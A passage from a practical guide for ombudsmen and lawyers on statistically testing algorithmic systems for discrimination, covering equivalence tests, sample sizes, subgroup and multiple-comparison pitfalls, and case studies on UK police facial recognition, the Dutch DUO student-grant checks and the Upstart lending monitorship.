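| Ten times as many people, 11.5% and 10% | 1.5 points | 0.5 to 2.5 | Pass |

The last gap is statistically significant, so a lawyer who looked only at significance would report a problem. The equivalence test shows that the gap, though real, is smaller than the minimum the ombudsman had decided to worry about.

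In Ms A's case, the agency would still have to justify the difference in flag rates if the equivalence test returned "insufficient information", because the rates meet the decision rule in the terms of reference. That result would mean the data cannot yet show whether the true gap exceeds 3 points, which matters if the agency argues that the gap is too small to be important.

### Who bears the cost of a small sample

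A small sample helps the respondent in a significance test. If Ms A's district had half as many people and the same flag rates, the 95% interval would run from −0.7 to 10.7 points. Because that interval includes zero, the complaint might fail even though the system's behaviour was unchanged. An agency therefore improves its chances by supplying few records or supplying them late.

In an equivalence test, the respondent is the party that needs enough data, because too little data produces a wide interval and the respondent cannot pass with one. Huang and Hooker think this is right when a company controls the system under test. It also suits the later stage of a European discrimination case, when the respondent must already prove that it did not discriminate. It would be too harsh on the respondent at the start, when the complainant may not have shown anything.

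Respondents with few minority customers can fairly object that even a system that treats every group equally may be unable to pass. Suppose a system flags 10% of people, whatever their origin. In a district the size of Ms A's, it could pass with a tolerance of 3 points only if it flagged exactly 40 of the 400 and 90 of the 900. To have an 80% chance of passing, the agency would need about 1,700 people in each group, and an honest small employer may never have that many applicants. The oversight body should not treat an inconclusive result as a finding of guilt. It should ask for data from more years or more districts and, if there are none, use evidence that does not depend on group size, such as a paired test or an inspection of the rules.

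### Who should set the tolerance

The tolerance is part of the decision rule, so the person who will decide the complaint should set it, after hearing both sides. A respondent would be tempted to choose a generous one, and a tester might prefer one that suits the available sample. How much inequality people should have to put up with is a legal judgement that depends on how heavy the burden is. Kayatta compares this with medicines, where a small increase in deaths matters much more than an equal increase in mild side effects.

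Huang and Hooker's results show that the choice of tolerance can decide whether a company passes. They analysed car insurance quotes from 34 companies in Illinois, all for the same invented driver, a 30-year-old schoolteacher with a clean record. After they adjusted for local claims costs and for Chicago, quotes were $34 to $158 a year higher in areas where at least half the residents were not white. Every company failed. The one with the smallest gap charged about 9% more in those areas. It failed because one of the two tolerances, taken from a proposal by Colorado's insurance regulator, was 5%. It would have passed under the other tolerance alone, which was based on the four-fifths rule and allowed 25%.

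The two researchers present these figures to illustrate the method. They could adjust for only two factors and used data on areas instead of individual customers. They also leave open what a tolerance should be based on. European courts have set no general figure for the tolerance, so a system that passes an ombudsman's equivalence test may still be unlawful.

Huang and Hooker also warn about regression, which testers use to adjust for several factors at once. The usual formula for the standard error treats whatever the regression cannot explain as random. A pricing algorithm always gives the same price for the same customer, so the unexplained part is not random. In the Illinois data, the corrected standard errors were between 0.7 and 1.8 times the usual ones. When the researchers checked whether the measure of local risk was standing in for race, they identified no insurers with the usual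 formula and 16 with the corrected one. A lawyer does not need to follow the derivation to ask whether the tester used "robust" standard errors. The simple formula for two flag rates does not have this problem.

### "No significant difference"

"No significant difference" means only that the data are compatible with equality, and they may be just as compatible with a large gap. Respondents often quote the phrase as if the test had found the groups to be equal. In the half-sized district, a tester could truthfully report no significant difference even though the best estimate of the gap was still 5 points and the true gap might be more than 10. VU Amsterdam's comparison of Robin Pocornie's exams with those of other students had a similar weakness.

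In Boston, the difference between black and white officers' rates of positive tests was not significant in five of the eight years taken separately, but black officers had the higher rate in all eight. Over the whole period, 55 of 4,222 tests on black officers and 30 of 10,835 tests on white officers were positive, a difference of more than seven standard errors. A respondent can make almost any gap statistically insignificant by dividing its records into years, offices or job grades.

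A report of no errors deserves the same caution. Kaye and Stern describe an experiment in which firearms examiners compared 45 pairs of cartridge cases from different guns and never wrongly matched a pair. If the true error rate were 6.5%, they would still have had about a 5% chance of a perfect record. Dividing three by the number of error-free cases gives roughly the highest error rate that the test leaves plausible. A face recognition company that reports no false matches in 300 attempts has shown a rate below about 1%, which could still mean many false matches at a busy station.

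### An average that hides a subgroup

Suppose 100 of the 400 people in Ms A's minority are single parents. The system flags 30 of them and 30 of the other 300. In the majority population, it flags 10% of both single parents and everyone else. The overall gap is still 5 points, but the minority's single parents face a gap of 20 points and its other members face none. An ombudsman who saw only the average would underestimate the harm to the single parents and recommend a remedy for people who do not need one.

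Accuracy figures can mislead in the same way. The maker of a home pregnancy test advertised it as 99.5% accurate because it had been wrong only once in 200 cases. As Kaye and Stern point out, only two of the 200 women were not pregnant, so the company had almost no evidence on how often the test would wrongly indicate a pregnancy.

Combining groups can also create a gap, as it did with claimants on variable and steady earnings. A lawyer should therefore ask for results for the combined group and for each group within it.

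A test may not detect unfair treatment of a very small group, however badly the system treats it. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates where this "no-power" zone begins. If a recruitment system rejects 90% of all applicants, rejecting every member of a group is statistically significant only if the group has at least 35 members. If the system rejects half of all applicants, nine rejections in a group of ten are enough.

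Fixed cut-offs can be unreliable for small groups. Ferrara and colleagues split the COMPAS data at random 20 times and applied a limit of 10 points to the gap. For one small group, the limit indicated unfairness in about half the splits and fairness in the rest, while their own test gave the same answer every time. Some auditors try to allow for size by multiplying each gap by the group's share of the population. This would reduce the 20-point gap for single parents to about 1.5 points, because they make up only 100 of the 1,300 claimants.

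### One comparison out of twenty

A tester who calculates four measures for five groups makes 20 comparisons. If there were no real differences and the comparisons were independent of one another, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would be statistically significant at the 5% level. A report that contained only that comparison would look like evidence of discrimination. A respondent could also publish only the comparisons it passes.

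The same gap can be good or poor evidence, depending on what else the tester tried. A common correction is to divide the 5% limit by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, the p-value has to be below 0.25%. The 5-point gap in flag rates in Ms A's case has a p-value of about 1%, so it would not meet that limit if someone had picked it from 20 results. But the ombudsman named only two main outcomes before the test, so the limit is 2.5% and the gap is still significant.

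The reader of a report cannot see this without asking. Kaye and Stern suggest asking experts how they chose their method, which alternatives they considered and what those alternatives showed. They also cite an expert panel's view that a lawyer who consults several experts in turn should not hide the earlier ones from the expert who finally gives evidence. Ferrara and colleagues urge auditors to report every measure they tested.

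### From the group to Ms A

The gap means 20 extra flags among members of Ms A's minority, though with an interval of 1 to 9 points the number could be anywhere from 4 to 36. The only way to find out whether Ms A's flag was one of them is to reconstruct her score.

A lawyer should also avoid treating Ms A's four checks in three years as independent events, like separate throws of a die. Her data hardly changed, so whatever raised her score the first time probably raised it again. It would therefore be wrong to multiply four 15% chances together and conclude that the odds against this happening by chance were about 2,000 to 1. The Boston police department raised a similar objection to combining eight years of tests, because many officers took the test every year. The court set the objection aside because the department had not developed it. In Ms A's case, the tester avoids the problem by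 counting people as well as flags.

### How many cases to ask for

An oversight body can estimate the necessary sample on one sheet of paper before it pays for a test. It needs the usual flag rate, which the agency can supply, and the smallest gap that would matter legally:

- people needed in each group = 8 × [rate A × (1 − rate A) + rate B × (1 − rate B)] ÷ gap²

To detect a gap between rates of 15% and 10%, the tester needs 8 × 0.2175 ÷ 0.0025, or about 700 people in each group. The 8 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the gap, with the usual 5% limit on false alarms. Detecting a gap half as large would take about 2,550 people in each group.

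Ms A's district has 900 people in one group and 400 in the other. A test there had roughly a 69% chance of detecting a 5-point gap, so the ombudsman ran a considerable risk of an unclear result. Adding people from the majority would have helped very little, because the smaller group limits the precision. Even with a million majority members, the standard error would only have fallen from 2.05 to about 1.8 points. The ombudsman would have done better to include a neighbouring district where more of the minority live.

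For an equivalence test, Huang and Hooker suggest using a pilot or an earlier test. With an 80% chance of a clear result, their formula comes to roughly:

- people needed = people in the pilot × 6.2 × (standard error in the pilot ÷ distance between expected gap and tolerance)²

If the first test in Ms A's district serves as the pilot, the expected gap is 5 points and the tolerance is 3, so they are 2 points apart. The ombudsman would need a sample of about 1,300 × 6.2 × (2.05 ÷ 2)², or 8,500 people, with the two groups in the same proportions. If the true gap were 3.5 points, the sample would have to be about 135,000. When a gap is that close to the tolerance, no affordable test will show whether it exceeds the tolerance, and the money is better spent on other evidence.

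Some complaints require only one figure, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that are wrong. About 1,070 randomly chosen questions are enough to estimate that share to within 3 percentage points, whether the public asks ten thousand questions a year or ten million. The precision of the estimate depends far more on the number of cases tested than on the proportion of all cases they represent, although respondents often object that a sample covers only a tiny part of their business. But testing more cases does not correct a bad selection. Ten thousand questions in formal English will not show how the chatbot answers people who write in slang.

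### Ten questions for any test report

1. What are the counts behind each percentage?
2. Which version of the system did the tester use, with which decision threshold, and do both match the decision in the complaint?
3. Whose cases are missing, and how did the tester decide who belongs to which group?
4. Does the ratio compare the people who bore the burden or those who escaped it, and what is it the other way round?
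5. How wide is the interval around each gap, and does it allow for people who appear in the data more than once?
6. If the report concludes that there is no difference, how large a gap could the test have missed?
7. Who set the tolerance or decision rule, and had that person already seen any results?
8. Which other measures, groups and periods did the tester or an earlier expert try, and what were the results?
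9. What are the figures for smaller groups within the main ones, before and after each adjustment?
10. Which statements about the complainant rest on her own data, and which only on her membership of a group?

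## What did tests of police facial recognition settle?

In 2017 South Wales Police was trialling live facial recognition. Cameras in the street record the faces of passers-by, and software compares each face with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. The software alerts officers if a face is similar enough to one on the watchlist, and otherwise deletes the image. Edward Bridges went to court over the force's use of the cameras, including their use on one day in December 2017 and another in March 2018. His case and the laboratory tests that followed settled how often certain software makes mistakes under stated conditions, but not whether the police should use it.

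### Bridges and the secret training data

Bridges argued, among other things, that the force had broken the public sector equality duty, which requires British public authorities to consider how their policies affect groups such as women and ethnic minorities. The lower court rejected this argument, partly because it had seen no evidence that the software was biased. The Court of Appeal said in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020) that this reasoning "put the cart before the horse". An authority must take reasonable steps to find out about effects it does not yet know of, so Bridges did not have to prove bias.

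The force pointed out that two people, at least one of them a police officer, had to agree before officers approached anybody. The judges did not think this was enough. People misidentify faces too, and checking individual matches gave the force no information about bias in the software.

An officer had also analysed 290 alerts, of which 82 were correct and 208 false. White people accounted for 98% of the correct alerts and 98.5% of the false ones, and he saw no bias. But this means only about five alerts were for people who were not white. He also could not calculate a false positive rate for each ethnic group, because nobody knew how many people from each had walked past the cameras. The software had deleted their faces to protect their privacy. A force with this safeguard therefore has to test its system on volunteers.

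NEC, the software's maker, refused to disclose which faces it had used in training. A manager stated that the training data included roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnic groups, but that the details were commercially sensitive. Anil Jain, a computer scientist whose evidence Bridges relied on, answered that without those details the force could not tell whether the software was biased. The Court of Appeal did not decide which of them was right. It accepted that NEC's secrecy might be understandable, but held that this did not excuse the police, because they could not delegate their duty.

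Both sides in Bridges concentrated on the training data, but a black-box test can measure errors without it, as the later tests did. *Proving algorithmic discrimination* (Maxwell and Tomlinson, 2020) treats the case as a decision about who must test the system, the government or the person affected. After Bridges, a British oversight body can criticise a public authority for failing to look for bias even if nobody has shown any. The Dutch institute, by contrast, did not blame Robin Pocornie's university for using exam software without testing it.

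### The trial in London and Cardiff

In August 2021 London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) obtained Home Office money for a test of facial recognition. The Met and South Wales Police had the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute, carry it out. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports the results. The NPL depended heavily on the forces whose system it was testing, because they provided the software licence, the custody photographs and some of the volunteers.

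The NPL recruited 405 people, most of them through agencies for film extras and the rest from the police cadets. They walked past police cameras during five real deployments in the summer of 2022. The NPL later ran the video through the software. To provoke false matches, it used a watchlist of about 178,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. The Met's own watchlists had fewer than 10,000. A longer list produces more false matches, which makes differences between groups easier to detect.

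The table gives the results at five decision thresholds. The software's default is 0.60.

| Decision threshold | Recognised when on the watchlist | False positive rate | Asian people with a false match (of 98) | Black people (of 111) | White people (of 170) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 4 | 11 | 0 |
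| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 8 | 22 | 3 |

At a decision threshold of 0.56, 20% of the Black participants had at least one false match, compared with 8% of the Asian and under 2% of the white participants, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. At 0.64, no participant had a false match. Anyone who asks whether this software is biased therefore has to specify the threshold. Mansfield recommends 0.60 or higher where operationally possible.

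The evidence that the software is fair at 0.60 is weaker than it sounds. The study counts a system as fair if differences between groups are not statistically significant. With slightly looser rules for detecting faces, the software recognised 89% of people on the watchlist at 0.60 and produced false matches for seven participants, of whom four were Asian, three were Black and none was white. If the seven had been picked at random from the three groups, the probability that none would be white was under 2%. This comparison is only suggestive because it was not planned beforehand, and age may be part of the explanation, since all seven were aged 21 to 30. But seven people are far too few to show that the groups have equal false match rates.

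False alert rates also depend on the watchlist. Mansfield estimated these rates for watchlists that reflected each force's arrests. With 10,000 photographs in London and a decision threshold of 0.56, about one in 920 Black women who walked past would trigger a false alert, compared with one in 5,800 white men. With 1,000 photographs in South Wales, white men had the highest estimated rate, at one in 32,000, while the rate for Black women was below one in 100,000. These estimates come from very few false matches, but they show why one force cannot simply adopt another's test result.

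According to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition*, the Met said the results gave it the confidence to resume its paused use of live facial recognition. Big Brother Watch, a privacy group, responded that the software was still not accurate enough. With a watchlist of 10,000 and a decision threshold of 0.60, the expected rate was one false alert for every 6,000 passers-by. On the London days of the trial, when 24,000 to 38,000 people walked past, that would have meant four to six false alerts a day. Both sides could accept this figure and still disagree about whether that many false alerts was tolerable.

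### The search tool on the Police National Database

Police also use facial recognition after a crime. An officer submits a photograph of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera, and the software returns the most similar faces from a database. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), British forces run about 25,000 such searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs. The Home Office and the police's chief scientific adviser commissioned a test of this tool in the winter of 2023, and the results came out on 4 December 2025.

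The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reuses the photographs from the 2022 trial, with 401 of the volunteers and about 180,000 custody images. The software comes from a different company, Cognitec, and uses a different scoring scale, so a threshold of 0.80 here is not necessarily stricter than 0.60 in the live system.

The NPL ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in the test database. The false positive rate is the share of these searches that returned at least one wrong person above the decision threshold:

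| Person in the submitted photograph | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0% | 0% | 0.04% | 2.4% | 11.6% |
| Asian | 0% | 0.2% | 4.0% | 18.6% | 43.7% |
| Black | 0% | 0.6% | 5.5% | 23.7% | 51.0% |
| Women | 0% | 0.4% | 3.8% | 18.7% | 41.7% |
| Men | 0% | 0.1% | 1.5% | 7.3% | 23.2% |
| White women | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
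| Asian women | 0% | 0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Black women | 0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| *Correct person found, if in the database* | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

These errors harm someone in the database rather than the person in the submitted photograph. The person harmed is usually of the same sex and ethnic group as the person in the photograph, and the police may then treat them as a suspect.

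At 0.80, the rate for Black people was nearly 140 times the rate for white people. At 0.70 it was only 4.4 times as high, but the gap between the two rates grew from about 5 percentage points to 39. The ratio at 0.80 is also unreliable, because the 0.04% rate for white people probably comes from a single person's photographs.

Raising the decision threshold to 0.90 removed the false matches but created a different inequality. The tool then found 98% of the Asian people who were in the database, 91% of the white people and 87% of the Black people. A missed match may benefit a suspect, but police also use the tool to identify missing people and the dead.

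The National Physical Laboratory points out that the photographs police submit can affect who gets wrongly listed more than the algorithm's bias does. It recalculated the results at 0.70 as if the photographs matched the ethnic origin and sex of people arrested in England and Wales. White men then made up the largest share of wrong top candidates, at 29%, but they accounted for 69% of the arrests. Black women made up 9% of the wrong top candidates and only 1% of the arrests, so the algorithm's bias still affected them strongly.

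None of these percentages applies directly to real searches, because the national database is about a hundred times as large as the one in the test. A low false positive rate grows roughly in proportion to the number of photographs in the database, so a rate of 0.2% at 0.85 could become something like 20%. The volunteers' photographs were also in focus and showed the whole face, unlike many images from security cameras.

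### Different readings of one report

The Home Office said in its summary that the tool was more likely to wrongly list people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". It also said that the tool found the correct person in over 99% of searches at the setting police used, but did not give the setting. In the NPL's results, the tool had a success rate of about 99% or more at decision thresholds of 0.80 or lower. For photographs of Black women, the false positive rate was 10% at 0.80 and 72% at 0.70. Someone who read only the summary could not tell which of these rates was closer to police practice.

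The Home Office relied mainly on human checks. A trained operator and then an investigator must look at every possible match, and the police reissued their guidance on these checks. The department also bought a new algorithm and asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use the tool.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, complained that it had heard about the bias late. Its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, said in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that the ICO had learned of it only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Regulators can avoid such delays by routinely asking about tests that are still under way.

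The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, concluded that police had used the technology "without adequate safeguards in place". Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces complained that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects, and successfully lobbied to use a version they knew was biased. Raising the decision threshold also gives investigators fewer potential suspects, because it removes some correct candidates along with the wrong ones. A test can measure this trade-off, but someone accountable has to decide how many wrongly listed people to accept for each extra correct match.

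In August 2025 the Equality and Human Rights Commission obtained permission to intervene in a High Court challenge to the Met's live facial recognition. It argued that the force's policy was incompatible with the rights to privacy, free expression and assembly. Measuring error rates could not settle that objection, because even software that never made a mistake would scan tens of thousands of people to find a few.

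The government justifies live facial recognition by its benefits. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, led to 173 arrests in about six months, and crime in the area was 10.5% lower than a year earlier. The arrests are relevant to whether the scanning is proportionate. The fall in crime is weak evidence that the cameras reduced crime without figures for similar areas that had no cameras.

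### Essex pauses its cameras

By March 2026, 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales were using live facial recognition, according to POST, Parliament's science research office. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) disclosed that Essex Police had paused its deployments after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks. *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, by Wilding and Booth, reports that academics had found the system significantly more likely to identify Black people than people from other ethnic groups.

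Black people may have a higher chance of being identified because the software produces more false alerts for those who are not wanted, or because it recognises wanted Black people more reliably than wanted white people. The second would not necessarily lead officers to stop more innocent people, but wanted white people would be more likely to get away. An oversight body would have to know which happened before recommending a remedy.

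The ICO has mostly used audits, which examine how forces handle personal data. Computer Weekly's *ICO publishes summary of police facial recognition audit* reports that the ICO was "encouraged" by its first audit, of South Wales and Gwent Police. A year later, in August 2026, its audits of a larger sample of forces showed mixed compliance with data protection law, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*.

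### What officers do with a match

Both NPL studies left out the human checks on which the Home Office relies. The police inspectorate examined those checks in a November 2026 report on retrospective searches and found that some investigators did not know that a match is a lead and not evidence, and that some had not made enough further enquiries before acting. In a few cases, officers had relied too heavily on the results. Users had also submitted photographs that were blurred or showed several faces, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article.

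These findings seriously weaken the argument that human checks cancel out the bias, but they do not show how often the checks fail. The NPL could measure this fairly cheaply because it already knows who is in each of its photographs. It could give trained operators candidate lists from its own searches and count, for each group, how often they confirm the wrong person.

Police arrested a man named Choudhury for a burglary 100 miles away after checks failed to catch a facial recognition error. He offered evidence that he had been in work meetings in Southampton that day, but officers took him into custody anyway, according to Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*. His photograph was on the police system only because of an earlier wrongful arrest. He has complained about Thames Valley Police.

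The NPL's error rates would be little help in deciding his complaint. An investigator would need the photograph the police submitted, the list of candidates with their scores, the decision threshold, and a record of what officers checked before arresting him. Those records may not exist. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch, police do not log their use of retrospective searches.

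An accuracy test also can't show whom officers choose to scan. Officers in South Wales can also photograph somebody with a phone and search for the face straight away. The 2023 study tested this with photographs that test staff took on the same model of phone, and the software was right every time. Bot Mutiny reports that people from ethnic minorities made up 24% of those South Wales Police selected for these checks in 2025, but about 7% of the population. The general population may be the wrong comparison group, since officers don't choose people at random. But the force would have to explain the difference, and its accuracy result would not help it do so.

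### A legal duty to test

In November 2026 the government announced a new law on police facial recognition. A new watchdog will be able to ask a court to stop a force that breaks the rules from using such technology. According to the Home Office, the government also intends to make clear that police technology must undergo independent tests for bias by age, sex and race.

The same announcement describes the new algorithm for retrospective searches as "highly accurate and without bias". A year earlier, the department had said more carefully that the algorithm "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation". The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested this algorithm, made by Idemia, on the photographs from the 2022 trial. It used them again in March 2026 to test a live system called Corsight Apollo 4 (National Physical Laboratory, 2026). Reusing the photographs makes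 the products easier to compare, but any peculiarity of these 400 or so people affects every result.

If the law requires only that an algorithm pass a test, a force could comply but use a decision threshold at which the algorithm would have failed. The watchdog could prevent this by approving each product only for a specified decision threshold and maximum database size, and by requiring a new test before a force changes either. Forces can start using the new algorithm in 2027.

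## Who can do the testing for a body without engineers?

The ombudsman needs someone to reproduce Ms A's score and calculate the flag rates, and someone to make sure those figures are relevant to her complaint. One person can occasionally do both, but the work will usually take two.

Most testers, including universities and auditing firms, have no access rights of their own. They get access only if the respondent agrees or the oversight body can use its powers on their behalf. The table compares the main candidates, assuming that the oversight body, not the respondent, commissions the work.

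| Tester | Independence | Legal access | Skill | Cost to the oversight body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance authority | Good against companies, less certain against its own government | Strong for high-risk systems | Product safety more than discrimination | Low |
| Public expert unit | The same | Through the authority it assists | High, mostly in online platforms | Low, if the unit takes the case |
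| National laboratory | Good, though it may need the respondent's equipment | By consent or through the oversight body | High in measurement | High |
| University | Good, unless the respondent funds it | By consent or through the oversight body | High but specialised | Moderate, and often slow |
| Non-profit auditor | Good, if it does not depend on a few clients | By consent or through the oversight body | High in bias testing | Moderate |
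| Commercial auditor | Weaker, because it may want the respondent as a client | By consent or through the oversight body | Varies widely | High |
| Court-appointed expert | Strong | Through the court's orders | Depends on the person | The parties usually pay |
| The respondent | None | Complete | Knows the system best | Lowest |

### Public testers

Article 84 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to designate one or more testing support structures, which test AI systems for market surveillance authorities and the Commission and give them technical advice. Ombudsmen and equality bodies cannot ask these structures for help, so Ms A's ombudsman would have to make an Article 77 request to the market surveillance authority and hope that it passed the work on to one of them.

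In July 2026, the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union left Article 84 unchanged but allowed the AI Office to appoint independent experts and auditors for the systems it supervises. If a company has broken the rules, the office can make it pay the full cost of the investigation, but a national rights body has no such budget guarantee.

Two public units already employ people who can do this kind of testing. PEReN, a French government service, lends data scientists to ministries and independent regulators. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, part of the Commission's research service, helps enforce EU law against the largest online platforms and search engines. Either unit could help with a complaint like the one about Facebook's job adverts, but testing a benefits agency's risk score is outside their usual work.

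National laboratories are good at measuring error rates under controlled conditions, as Britain's did for police facial recognition. Universities have more experience testing for discrimination. Over the past decade, computer scientists have developed many ways to measure differences between groups and to correct models, according to *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), a report from Eindhoven University of Technology. But a researcher may prefer the newest method to one a judge can follow. A university is also no more independent than anyone else when it tests its own software, as VU Amsterdam did after Robin Pocornie's complaint.

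The respondent should usually do some of the work, since it can extract records and run old versions of the system faster than an outsider. The tester can write the program and watch the respondent's staff run it. Letting the respondent choose the question is riskier, as the Dutch student-grant agency, DUO, learned.

### The Dutch student-grant checks

From 2012 to 2023, DUO gave a risk score to every student who received the grant for living away from home. The score depended on the student's age, type of education and distance from the parents' address. Staff went through the resulting list and decided whom to investigate, and a contractor visited the students' homes.

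In 2019 DUO checked this risk profile for direct discrimination and found none. It apparently did not consider indirect discrimination, according to Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024). In 2022 DUO proposed asking a third party to look for blind spots, but it acknowledges in its *Intern onderzoek controle uitwonendenbeurs* (2024) that it had not done so by June 2023. That month, journalists reported that 367 of 376 students whom lawyers were helping in disputes over the checks had a migration background.

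DUO then hired Algorithm Audit, the non-profit auditor, and the education minister separately hired the accounting firm PwC. DUO was therefore paying for one of the two investigations into its own conduct. Algorithm Audit worked from information DUO supplied and could not tell whether it had received every relevant document.

Its first report had no data on migration background, because the national statistics office had not yet supplied any. It found that staff had selected students living within two kilometres of their parents much more often than the risk scores explained. It also used two random samples, of 387 and 293 students, to see whether the profile's criteria predicted misuse of the grant. The evidence for age and type of education was insufficient, while distance from the parents' home predicted misuse better, but only for certain distances.

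The report also called the profile "effective", DUO's own term. In 2014, checks using the profile found misuse in 38.9% of cases, compared with 3.6% in that year's random sample. But staff chose whom to visit after seeing the scores, so the higher figure measured the whole process, not just the profile. DUO's director-general nevertheless wrote in the foreword to the internal investigation that the profile had been simple and effective. A tester should summarize its findings in its own words, because the respondent is likely to quote the summary.

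In May 2024 the statistics office supplied group totals covering more than 300,000 grant recipients. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) compared students with a non-European migration background with students of Dutch origin, mainly using figures from 2014. The profile classed the first group as high-risk 2.0 times as often, and staff selected them for a home visit 6.2 times as often. Students in the first group were 3.0 times as likely to have a visit that found no misuse.

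A tester who examined only the software would have reported the first of these ratios and missed most of the disparity. Even among students the profile had classed as high-risk, staff were 5.5 times as likely to select those with a non-European background. Algorithm Audit found no sign of prejudice by individual officials and suggested that work instructions could have contributed, for example by excluding student housing from visits. Its assignment did not cover how the disparity in manual selection arose. It also could not establish whether misuse was more common in one group, because the random samples were too small.

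### What the government did with the results

Algorithm Audit had declined to say whether the checks were discriminatory because that was a legal question. The minister answered that question in March 2024, relying on PwC's finding that DUO had probably checked people in neighbourhoods with many residents of migrant origin more often than the profile predicted. According to Ad Valvas, the minister wrote that the later figures suggested the bias was "even more pronounced than we thought".

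The random samples mattered as much as the ratios, because they showed that age and type of education did not reliably predict misuse, so the government could not defend them as suitable or necessary criteria. In October 2024 a court threw out the evidence from one student's home visit because the selection had been discriminatory. The following month the government decided to cancel all fines and repayment demands based on the old selection process, for an expected 10,000 students. According to Ministerie van OCW's *Vervolgstappen controle uitwonendenbeurs*, the education minister's letter to parliament, this would include students who had deliberately cheated. Computable reports that the Dutch data protection authority also found DUO's use of the algorithm discriminatory and unlawful.

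By April 2026 the state had accepted liability for damage. It plans to offer €500 to students who had a home visit but no penalty, and €2,000 plus interest to those who had to pay. Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026) puts the expected cost at €80 million, about half of it for administration. DUO will handle the claims itself, although some students doubt that it can be objective.

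A test that the respondent paid for therefore contributed to a large remedy, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. Journalists were following the case, a second firm was investigating for the minister, and parliament received the reports. Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education* also makes the statistics office's data available, so others can repeat the calculations. A small employer that commissions an audit after one complaint faces none of this scrutiny.

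A state commission later concluded that DUO had not sufficiently investigated alternatives to the algorithm, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*. In the United States, an independent monitor spent several years studying the question of alternatives at a single lender.

### Upstart and the less discriminatory model

Upstart is an online lender that uses AI to assess loan applications. Two civil rights and consumer groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, were concerned that its use of educational criteria could disadvantage communities of colour. They and Upstart agreed to appoint the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The firm served from 2020 to 2024 and brought in two specialist companies, so the team had both lawyers and people who could test the model.

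The monitor had to examine whether Upstart could use a less discriminatory model without losing accuracy, and to publish its reports, but it could only make recommendations. It found disparities in approvals for Black applicants, according to Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024). It found no disparities in prices and no evidence that the model's variables served as close proxies for protected groups. Upstart called the approval disparities an industry-wide problem rooted in decades of racial inequity, according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

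Relman Colfax (2024) also identified an alternative model that would probably have been viable and would have caused smaller disparities for Black applicants. But Upstart updated its own model before the monitor had finished the analysis for its third report in 2022, so the monitor could no longer recommend swapping the old model for the alternative. It instead recommended that Upstart apply the same search to its current and future models.

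By the final report in March 2024, Upstart had adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations, but the two still disagreed about the alternative model. Upstart said the model would make predictions unacceptably less accurate, and proposed one of its own. The monitor did not validate Upstart's claims for its proposed model, and the parties reached an impasse.

They disagreed about how close a model's performance must be to count as equally good. Suppose the existing model predicts repayment correctly for 90.0% of borrowers and the alternative for 89.8%, and each figure could easily be off by half a point. If the alternative has to match the existing model exactly, it fails, even though the difference could be chance. Relman Colfax argued for taking this uncertainty into account, since nobody knows precisely how any model will perform. According to American Banker's *In AI-based lending,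 is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?*, the firm's final report warned against treating an alternative as unworkable just because its performance isn't exactly equal.

Upstart's concern has some merit. A difference of 0.2 points may be real, and across a very large number of loans it could cost a lender a lot of money. If a lender had to accept every loss of accuracy too small to measure, its model could also become noticeably worse after several changes. But requiring exactly equal accuracy is too strict, because almost any two models will differ slightly on a test. An oversight body that might recommend another model should ask both sides how much accuracy the respondent can reasonably lose, preferably expressed in money, and set a limit before anyone builds the alternative.

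The joint appointment still worked better than a dispute between two hired experts might have. The public learned about both the disparities and the disagreement, and neither side could dismiss the monitor as the other's choice.

### New York lets employers choose the auditor

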